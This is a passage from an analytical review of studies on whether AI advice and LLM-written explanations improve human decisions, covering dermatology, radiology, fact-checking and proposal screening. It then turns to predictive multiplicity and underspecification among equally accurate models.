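The second assumption is that all errors are equally bad. At the study's accuracy, the benefit of the explanation would disappear if an error caused by wrong advice counted about 3.7 times as much as an error prevented by right advice. That is quite possible for melanoma, because an explanation that reassures someone about a melanoma may delay their visit to a doctor, while one that worries someone about a harmless mole may only lead to an unnecessary visit. The advice also raised people's accuracy on naevi by 11.1 points but on melanomas, the more serious diagnosis, by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

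Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, attributes the lay participants' improvement to greater reliance on a good model. According to Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Ghassemi warns that both AI and explanations can trigger automation bias, and that users who rely on the model can't recover when it is wrong. She would prefer tools that point out subtle signs that people have missed.

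### Physicians naming skin diseases

The second experiment's task was much harder. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians, with six years of practice on average, to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up by itself), Lyme disease, or a rare skin lymphoma. The rest showed one of 30 other conditions. The forms of advice were the same as before, except that GPT-4V now wrote for a medical reader.

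Without advice, physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. Every form of advice improved both figures considerably.

| Form of advice | Gain in first diagnosis (points) | Gain in any of three diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar photographs | 21.0 | 43.8 |
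| Language-model explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

The prediction alone helped physicians most with the first diagnosis, which Zewe reports as the main result for clinicians, but the heat map helped most on the three-diagnosis measure. Chance could explain either ranking. The first-diagnosis gain was 8.1 points smaller with the language model than with the prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. The results therefore don't support the claim that explanations help physicians, nor do they establish that explanations hurt them.

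Physicians made little use of the advice, whatever form it took. The classifier was right on about 79% of the photographs, but physicians who saw its answers were right only about 33% of the time with their first diagnosis and 60% of the time when all three of their diagnoses counted. The advice improved accuracy more when all three counted, which suggests that many physicians kept their own first choice and added the classifier's answer below it. They missed far more correct diagnoses by relying on the classifier too little than they could have missed by relying on it too much, and none of the explanations solved the problem of underreliance.

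Some scepticism would have been wise in practice, though, because the classifier's balanced accuracy on the four main conditions was only 48% in tests. It was right so often in the experiment because the researchers chose photographs to produce that result. A physician who learned to follow it there would have followed many more wrong answers in a clinic than in the experiment.

### Did the physicians resist bad advice?

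When the classifier was wrong, none of the four forms of advice changed physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors because they could check an explanation against their own knowledge, whereas lay people used it to form an opinion in the first place.

This may be right, but the measure is a weak test of it. Lay people got about 70% of their answers right before they saw the advice, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot. Physicians got about 11.5% right. Each of them saw two or three wrong predictions, so on average wrong advice could overturn only about 0.3 correct first diagnoses per physician. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in her accuracy. To measure overreliance in this task, researchers would need to count how often physicians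 adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave it to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they got nothing right when the classifier was wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). That fits the idea that expertise protects people from following wrong advice, but a physician who knows more dermatology will get more of these cases right even if she is just as inclined to follow advice.

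The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%). Each lay person saw only two wrong predictions, and someone who is bad at recognising melanomas is more likely to get both of those photographs wrong even without the classifier's influence.

Columbia DBMI makes the stronger claim that resistance rises directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's figures only partly support this. People with 10 to 20 years of experience deferred clearly less than those with one to three years, but the difference for those with more than 20 years was small and not significant.

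The language model's explanations did help physicians in one way. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without advice and 0.49 with these explanations, a significant improvement. The improvement held even when the classifier was wrong, while the other forms of advice made the correlation worse. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can send the patient to a specialist. This could help patients more than a few points of accuracy on photographs, but the experiment did not track referrals to see whether patients would benefit.

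### Seeing the advice first

In each experiment, half of the participants answered before seeing the advice, as in the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The other half saw the advice together with the photograph, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The two groups' final accuracy differed by only half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

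Showing the advice first may have made people more likely to defer to it. The share of deferential participants was about 8 percentage points higher among lay people and up to 19 points higher among physicians, with the largest increase in the group given the language model's explanations. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference even in physicians. But in the preprint's adjusted analysis, the increase among physicians given those explanations was 12 points and not significant (P = 0.15), so his claim is plausible but not established.

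Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the classifier's. They also suggest that tools for the public show similar photographs instead of prose, because comparing photographs takes more active effort. Their results only partly support the second suggestion. Similar photographs misled lay people less than the language model did, but more than the prediction without an explanation, which was the safest of the four displays when the advice was wrong.

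### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the more favourable study. In it, 101 radiologists from the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a series of picture puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

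The researchers assigned 24 radiologists to work alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, which this time made the diagnosis itself. It produced the advice in three formats, each from a different instruction:

| Format | Average length | Diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a reason | 209 words | 65% first, 80% any of five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
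| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasons beat the standard output by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues believe this is because the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. If so, this is the kind of benefit we would expect from the argument for explanations in oversight.

However, the experiment really compares short explanations with long ones. The researchers describe the standard output as a diagnosis without an explanation, but it could include a brief rationale. In their printed example, it cites a tumour in the eye and its apparent spread to the liver and bones as grounds for diagnosing metastatic cancer. The long explanations also don't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. In the same example, the step-by-step version gives the diagnosis before the reasons,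 so those written steps can't have led to it.

Another difficulty is that asking GPT-4 for reasons changed its advice. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it had to explain step by step, and 15 with the standard instruction. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons therefore got slightly better advice as well as a longer explanation.

### Where the radiologists' gain came from

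In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasons did not make radiologists any better at rejecting a model's wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the standard output. The standard group also had cases where the explanation was right but the diagnosis was wrong, and radiologists gave the model's diagnosis in 25.0% of those.

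The change was in how often radiologists accepted correct diagnoses. With the standard output, they accepted 90.1% of these when the explanation was also correct and 81.2% when it was flawed. With step-by-step reasons, the figures were 90.8% and 94.0%. Acceptance rose mainly when the explanation was flawed, so the increase is hard to attribute to careful checking of the explanations.

Under the formula for team accuracy, correct advice that radiologists accepted accounts for at least 0.80 × 90.8 = 72.6% of all their answers with step-by-step reasons. With the standard output, it accounts for at most 0.75 × 90.1 = 67.6%. The difference is at least 5 points, so most of the 7.2-point advantage, and perhaps all of it, came from better advice and radiologists' greater readiness to accept it.

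An explanation that led radiologists to accept more right diagnoses and no more wrong ones would be useful, even if it didn't help them find errors. Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to tell whether the reasons had this effect or the step-by-step version happened to be right on different patients, but the results were mixed.

The researchers first looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. On those patients, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the standard output and 95.8% with the ranked list. Step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect, and the ranked list, which had done worst of the three overall, did slightly better than they did. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the patients for whom advice made the most difference. It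 also uses fewer cases, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points.

Another analysis included all the patients and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still significantly higher with step-by-step reasons than with the standard output, by a factor of about 1.7. But this adjustment doesn't fully account for how difficult each case was. Radiologists can correct more of a format's errors if those errors occur on easy cases rather than hard ones.

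The result was also sensitive to who was in each group. Each format had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so a few very good ones could noticeably shift the average. After adjustment for experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was significant only at the 10% level. Adjusting for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. That adjustment is probably too strict, because detailed explanations are inherently longer.

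Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. If longer texts led less patient radiologists to quit, those who remained would look better than average.

### The ranked list

Radiologists did much better with the step-by-step text than with the ranked list, and length alone doesn't explain this because the two were about the same length. The list's first diagnosis was wrong more often, and radiologists accepted a wrong first diagnosis in 63.3% of cases when its explanation was right and 80.0% when the explanation was also wrong. These rates were more than twice as high as with either of the other formats.

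This is surprising, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth. But the correct diagnosis was on the list for 80% of the patients, and it was second for three of the seven patients whose first listed diagnosis was wrong. For those three, radiologists only had to choose the second diagnosis over the first, and the reasons given for each apparently didn't help enough of them do so.

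With every format, radiologists were less accurate than the language model alone. Even when it gave step-by-step reasons, they lost more accuracy by overruling its correct diagnoses than they gained by correcting its wrong ones.

### Do specialists benefit more?

The two studies may not contradict each other, since lesion photographs and step-by-step reasons about scans are very different kinds of advice. The table compares their results with those of the two melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues, whose explanations were based on established diagnostic criteria.

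| Study | Participants | Gain from explanation over plain advice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | +2.9 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | −8.1 (not significant) |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | 116 clinicians | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | 76 dermatologists | +2.8 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | +7.2 (with more accurate advice) |

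The rows for Xu and Spitzer compare a language model's explanation (a few bullet points in Xu's study, step-by-step reasons in Spitzer's) with the plainest display in each study. Both significant gains are among specialists working in their own field. This may be because a dermatologist can judge whether a grey pattern in a lesion counts towards melanoma, which a primary care physician often can't do. If so, a hospital should give explanations to its specialists and predictions alone to everyone else.

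The 2025 melanoma study offers some indirect support. Chanda and colleagues tracked dermatologists' eye movements and found that they fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex. The dermatologists seem to have worked harder on the cases that needed checking. But they also did this when the system gave no explanations, so the extra effort may have come more from the disagreement than from the explanations.

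The radiologists provide a more direct test, because some were generalists and others specialised in an area such as the brain or the abdomen. If expertise makes explanations useful, specialists should have gained most from step-by-step reasons on patients in their own area. On those patients, specialists did 13.0 points better with step-by-step reasons than specialists working alone, and 7.9 points better with the standard output. Step-by-step reasons therefore improved their results by about 5 points over the standard output, compared with 7 points for all radiologists on all patients.

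## Do explanations written by language models help people judge the answer?

A heat map comes from a fixed calculation on a classifier's parameters, so a developer can't simply request one that supports a different answer. A language model, however, can write fluent reasons for almost any answer. In the dermatology experiments, GPT-4V explained the classifier's labels whether or not they were right. Outside medicine, a single language model usually gives both the answer and the reasons, but the reasons may not describe how it reached the answer.

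### Reasons for any answer

A language model's explanation can be only loosely connected to its answer. To prepare explanations for an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a few facts about a person and asked whether that person earned more than $108,000 a year. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" first and then explain. By changing only the final instruction, the researchers got a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, and one in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies for each person. The answer was the same all three times for 56 of the 58 people.

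One of them was a 28-year-old manager with a degree and large capital gains, who worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o answered "yes". The neutral explanation was that executives often receive bonuses and stock options that make up for short hours. The persuasive explanation was that the short hours could mean her hourly pay was high. The propaganda version called the short hours a strategic choice that made her more productive, and described her as wielding her degree "like a sword of triumph".

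The answer came before these texts, so they can't have led to it. They may still mention the facts that did. All three cite the capital gains, for example, which are a good reason to expect a high income. But all three also explain away the short working week, the main fact against the answer, so a reader can't tell from them how much that fact affected the answer.

If a model writes its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can at least influence the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking system that works this way. It is a version of Gemini that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and then gives a verdict on the sentence.

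The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs whose output had the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The system's answer was the majority verdict of these runs, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. Users who saw the system's reasoning saw the text of only one run that had reached the majority verdict. A second model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of such texts, picked the one it scored highest.

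Suppose 20 runs classify a sentence as accurate and 13 classify it as inaccurate. The user reads only the best-rated argument for "accurate". That argument is a real record of one run, but it doesn't describe the vote that decided the verdict.

An unfaithful explanation could still help someone judge an answer if it pointed them to something they could check. Three experiments outside medicine have tested whether such explanations help.

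### Screening proposals for a competition

MIT Solve runs competitions for projects that address social problems. In 2024, 228 people screened 48 proposals submitted to its competition on global health equity and decided which should go on to the next round. Of the screeners, 72 were experts affiliated with MIT Solve and 156 came from a wider community. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: working without AI, seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or seeing the recommendation with a written rationale.

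The researchers have written up this experiment several times, and their conclusions have changed. An early draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that GPT-4's recommendations made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a factual criterion, including a rationale made little difference to how screeners responded. When the criterion was subjective, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and other screeners responded alike.

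This difference fits the idea that people rely less on an argument when they can verify the conclusion themselves. A screener can check a factual objection against the application, but she can't do that with a judgment such as how original an idea is, so a well-written argument can influence her more.

The draft also reported that screeners who clicked more on the page when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to overrule the recommendation, particularly if they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues took this as early evidence of closer scrutiny. But screeners who already disagree with a recommendation have more reason to look around the page, so their doubts may have caused the clicks.

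These results describe how screeners used the advice, not whether they made better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), also examined the quality of decisions. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with GPT-4's help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its rejections. They also made better decisions than screeners working alone, but those who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only the recommendations.

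The newest version is less favourable to rationales. It found that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The rationales made screeners particularly likely to follow GPT-4's recommendations to reject a proposal, even when those were wrong, so screeners rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

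In the conference paper, screeners with rationales still did better than screeners without any help, but that advantage is gone in the newest version. Both versions have the same numbers of screeners and proposals, so the change probably comes from a new analysis rather than new data, and a result that changes with the analysis deserves some caution. Neither version provides evidence that rationales improved on the recommendation alone.

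*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, Okoone's summary of the newest version, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked alone. If rationales make people more compliant, agreement should have been higher with them. The figures are still compatible with that claim if rationales mainly increased agreement with rejections and slightly reduced agreement with recommendations to pass. This would also explain why, according to the summary, screeners with rationales advanced fewer weak proposals but rejected more good ones.

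Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. A weak proposal that gets through the first round takes some of later reviewers' time, but they can still reject it. A good proposal that fails usually cannot re-enter the competition. The experts' judgment is also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. The panel's four experts could have undervalued an unconventional idea, as GPT-4 did.

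Lane and colleagues think the style of the rationales influenced screeners. Screeners agreed more often when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria, which suggests they treated a coherent story as a sign of a correct recommendation. But consistent rationales may have been easier to write for proposals that were clearly good or clearly bad, and screeners would have agreed with GPT-4 on those anyway. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to vary it while keeping the case and the answer the same.

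### Neutral and persuasive wording

Marusich and colleagues did this with their three sets of explanations. They recruited 320 people online and registered their hypotheses in advance. Half judged people's incomes, and the other half judged whether secondary school students would pass a course, based on facts such as their study time and absences. GPT-4o answered correctly about three-quarters of the time on incomes and about two-thirds of the time on students.

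Each participant made 20 decisions, either with the prediction alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation. The text appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping it. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (P = 0.44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive text to make people follow the model more often and decide less accurately. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive version had a similar but non-significant effect, and the propaganda version had less effect, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. A developer therefore can't prevent extra reliance just by asking the language model for a neutral tone.

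GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so following it more often should have made people more accurate, unless their acceptance of wrong answers rose more than twice as much as their acceptance of right ones. An unplanned analysis suggests this may have happened. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and sometimes more, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

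However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy. Each reader made only 20 decisions, so chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With 80 readers for each kind of explanation, the difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. Haag's pooled estimate for older kinds of explanation, about one point, would fall within that margin.

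Persuasive text had no advantage in other unplanned comparisons. The share of participants who were more accurate than GPT-4o was about 30% with its predictions alone, 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive explanations and 24% with propaganda, but these differences were not significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the propaganda, even though timing started only when the whole text was on the screen.

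Feedback, which Berger and colleagues think explanations need, produced no measurable improvement here either. But twenty decisions may be too few for people to learn which of a model's equally fluent arguments to trust.

Fluent text can also make a judge more confident without making the judgment better. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that explanations written by a language model did not improve the accuracy of a language-model judge on any of five tasks but did raise its stated confidence. A control text without useful content showed that confidence rose because text was present, not because of its content. The explanations also made it harder for the judge to recognise that predictions on unfamiliar kinds of data were unreliable. Because the judge was a language model, these results are only indirect evidence about people, but they resemble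 the earlier finding that empty explanations raised people's trust in a recommender system.

### Showing evidence instead of arguments

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system produces search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score, so the researchers could test which of these helped people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that an earlier version of Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had established whether each sentence was accurate.

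People recruited online classified 75.1% of the sentences correctly on their own, and the system 87.7%. With a gap this large, asking people to review every verdict could easily have made the results worse. The researchers instead accepted the system's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the remaining 280 sentences. The system was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several unaided people was right on 71.3%. Dividing the work this way, without yet showing anyone an explanation, raised accuracy over all sentences to 89.3%, higher than people or the system achieved alone.

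The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so it may work a little less well on new sentences. The method also requires a confidence score that is roughly calibrated, as this one was.

For the difficult sentences, Jain and colleagues then compared nine displays against a condition with no assistance, with about 72 people in each of the ten conditions. The next table shows how often individuals were right in three of them.

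| What people saw | All difficult sentences | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others because the system was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 = 69.8.

People shown the full argument and its verdict did about 15 points better than unaided people when the system was right and about 16 points worse when it was wrong. Lay people showed the same pattern in the dermatology study. Quotations improved performance by only 8 points when the system was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

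One reason may be that a system can find the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, while someone who sees only the quotations can draw the right one. The quotations were also reliable in a way that the reasoning wasn't, because a program had checked that they matched the search results word for word. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, whether the system was right or wrong. People may have ignored them.

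The quotations helped people with the task itself by saving them much of the searching. They hardly explained the system's answer, since people in the quotation group never saw its verdict. A person can oversee a model by redoing part of its work with better tools, without knowing how the model reasoned.

Two of the other displays also led people to do significantly worse than unaided people when the system was wrong. One showed the system's verdict with its reasoning, and the other showed the verdict with a confidence score. People who saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, did slightly but not significantly worse. A verdict seems to mislead people most when something else on the screen supports it.

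The advantage of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. They were significantly better than no assistance (P = 0.023), but the researchers tested nine displays against the same control, and a strict correction for nine tests would require a P-value below about 0.006. Quotations also weren't significantly better than the full argument with its verdict. In a further experiment, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Quotations raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4% in that experiment, which wasn't a significant gain. The bonus didn't make people more accurate or reduce their dependence on help, unlike the higher pay in the maze experiments.

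*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar result on fact-checking in general. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, showing people retrieved passages avoided overreliance. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim also reduced it, but they made people reject more of the model's correct answers.

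Jain and colleagues also tried a two-sided display. The system's 50 runs often disagreed about a difficult sentence, so the researchers could show the best-rated text for "accurate" beside the best-rated text for "inaccurate". People who saw both were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than without help, though the difference was not significant. The two arguments together were twice as long as any other display, and many people may not have read them. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for a given side, so better arguments might help more.

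### What practice changes

In the final test of the whole procedure, the system decided the sentences it was confident about, and several people aided by quotations voted on the rest. Accuracy was 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided people. But the aided group was open to people who had taken part in the earlier experiments, and practice may have made them better.

A later round of experiments supports this suspicion. Unaided people from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. When they voted on the difficult sentences without help, the whole procedure reached 90.3% accuracy. Practice could therefore account for perhaps half of the two-point gain, although the comparison is rough because each sentence received fewer votes in the later round.

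Quotations no longer improved these more practised people's accuracy on the difficult sentences. A display that added the system's verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were alone (P = 0.004). They had become better at the task, but the system was still wrong on four in ten of these sentences, so following it could reduce their accuracy more than before.

The researchers' division of labour also affects which display looks best. On sentences where the system was more confident, some other displays helped people more than quotations did, because deferring to the system was usually right. But the system was more accurate than people on those sentences whatever they saw, so there was little reason to involve people. An explanation can therefore look useful in a test on all cases even if it mainly helps people with cases a model could decide alone.

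Asking people to review confident answers has another drawback. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report a separate online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. People also gave AI predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. A reviewer can therefore overrule good advice on some sentences and barely check others.

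The results suggest that a company with fact-checkers should show them the doubtful sentences and relevant quotations, but not the model's verdict. The company should repeat the test as its staff gain experience, because a display that helps a new employee may hinder the same person a few months later.

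## How can models with equal accuracy differ?

The second claim concerns how a hospital chooses a classifier, before any doctor sees its advice. Suppose the hospital tests two skin classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs, and each labels 900 correctly. If both make the same 100 errors, they give identical answers on every photograph, because only two answers are possible. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 200 photographs, so one patient in five would get a different answer from the other classifier. If their errors are unrelated, they would disagree on about 180.

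Two classifiers can also make the same number of errors but of different kinds. If 500 of the photographs show melanomas, one classifier might miss 10 melanomas and raise 90 false alarms, while the other misses 90 and raises 10. The hospital can find this difference in the same test by counting the two kinds of error separately. Even when those counts match, the classifiers may classify particular patients differently or fail under different conditions.

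### How close is a tie?

Two measured accuracies are rarely identical, so the hospital has to decide which gaps to take seriously. When both classifiers give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements affect the gap. If the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss that decides which of them is right. With d disagreements among n photographs, the gap in accuracy then has a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of

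√d / n.

With 200 disagreements among 1,000 photographs, the standard error is 14.1/1,000, or 1.4 percentage points. If only chance separates the models, the gap between them will be within about twice the standard error 95% of the time, so the hospital should treat a gap under roughly 3 points as a statistical tie.

| Photographs | Disagreements | Standard error of the gap | Largest gap that chance easily explains |
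|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

A larger test can therefore show which of two classifiers is more accurate on photographs of this kind, if either is. Adding more of these photographs won't distinguish classifiers that are equally accurate on them, even if the two behave very differently elsewhere.

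### Counting the people affected

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) recount in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that Breiman used it to warn against misusing explanations. If several models fit the data equally well but give different accounts of how the data arose, nobody can tell from the fit which account is correct.

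*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the set of such models formally. Let F be all models of a given kind, such as all those that add up weighted features. Let L(f, Z) be the loss of model f on a random case Z, and E its average over the whole population. Given a reference model f_ref and a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : E L(f, Z) ≤ E L(f_ref, Z) + ε}.

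If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is the error rate. If the reference model is wrong 10% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong at most 11% of the time. The reference can be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart in an emergency room.

Predictive multiplicity means that models in such a set give different answers on individual cases. To measure it, Marx and colleagues start from a baseline classifier h₀, usually the most accurate one, and take all classifiers whose error on the training data is within ε of its error. Calling this set S, they define two quantities:

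ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if h and h₀ disagree on person i and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one rival model gives a different answer than the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single rival.

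Marx and colleagues give a small example of how much two equally accurate models can differ. It has 100 cases described by two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each combination.

| Features present | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Only the second | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Only the first | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
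| Both | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

Every model is 75% accurate, but each gets a different quarter of the cases wrong (in bold). Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because the answer in every case depends on which model the developer picked.

Marx and colleagues then measured both quantities in real data, including records on 5,380 people that the news organisation ProPublica had published for its investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The best model of weighted features for predicting who would be rearrested was wrong on 32.7% of the training data. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate model of the same kind that gave that person the opposite prediction. For 44% of people, that model's error was within one percentage point of the best model's. A single model within the same margin changed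 the predictions for 17% of people.

On held-out data, that rival was wrong 34.5% of the time and the best model 33.4%. The test set had about 1,080 people, and the two models disagreed on 15.1% of them, or roughly 160. By the formula above, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points, so the measured gap of 1.1 points is too small to show that either model is more accurate.

Across eight datasets on rearrest and similar outcomes, ambiguity at the one-point margin ranged from 4% to 53%. These tasks are unusually hard, with error rates of about a third, and less accurate models can disagree on more cases. Two models can differ only where at least one is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. For the COMPAS data, that limit is about 66%, and the measured discrepancy was 17%. For a skin classifier with an error rate of 10%, the limit is 21%.

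The result also depends on how thoroughly one searches for competing models. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with a standard software package instead of searching exhaustively, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. So a developer who trains a few models and sees them agree hasn't shown that all comparably accurate models would agree. But the exhaustive search includes models that nobody would have trained in practice, so 44% is the share of answers that could change, not the share that would change in a typical choice between two products.

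The choice of model affects some groups much more than others. In data on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022), which extends the measures to models that output probabilities, reports a different order for rearrest, with an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. It also found that ambiguity and discrepancy depend on which performance measure defines a "good" model, such as AUC or average loss. A multiplicity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the margin, the measure and the kind of model.

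Multiplicity limits what people can learn from an explanation of one prediction. Suppose a judge reads a faithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will be rearrested. An equally accurate model might predict the opposite and have an equally faithful explanation. Marx and colleagues point out that such conflicting explanations are possible for 44% of the COMPAS predictions. To learn that the prediction depended on the choice of model, the judge would need the other models' predictions.

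*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers how well the systems perform for specific individuals, and that disagreement among similarly accurate models is a suitable way to measure this. Calibrated confidence scores don't replace this measurement, because two well-calibrated models can give the same person conflicting predictions.

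### The same training, a different model

Rival models can come from the same company and the same method. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and testing it on the held-out data doesn't show whether it will do badly on other kinds of data.

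Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Growth of 0.1 a day fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 equally well. In the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%. The software's forecast depends on the values it starts its search from.

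Neural networks have far more parameters than this, so their training data leave much more undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets random choices in training such as the network's starting values. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger and more accurate classifier, varying only how its final round of training began. They tested both groups on distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

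| | ResNet-50: average (standard deviation) | BiT: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
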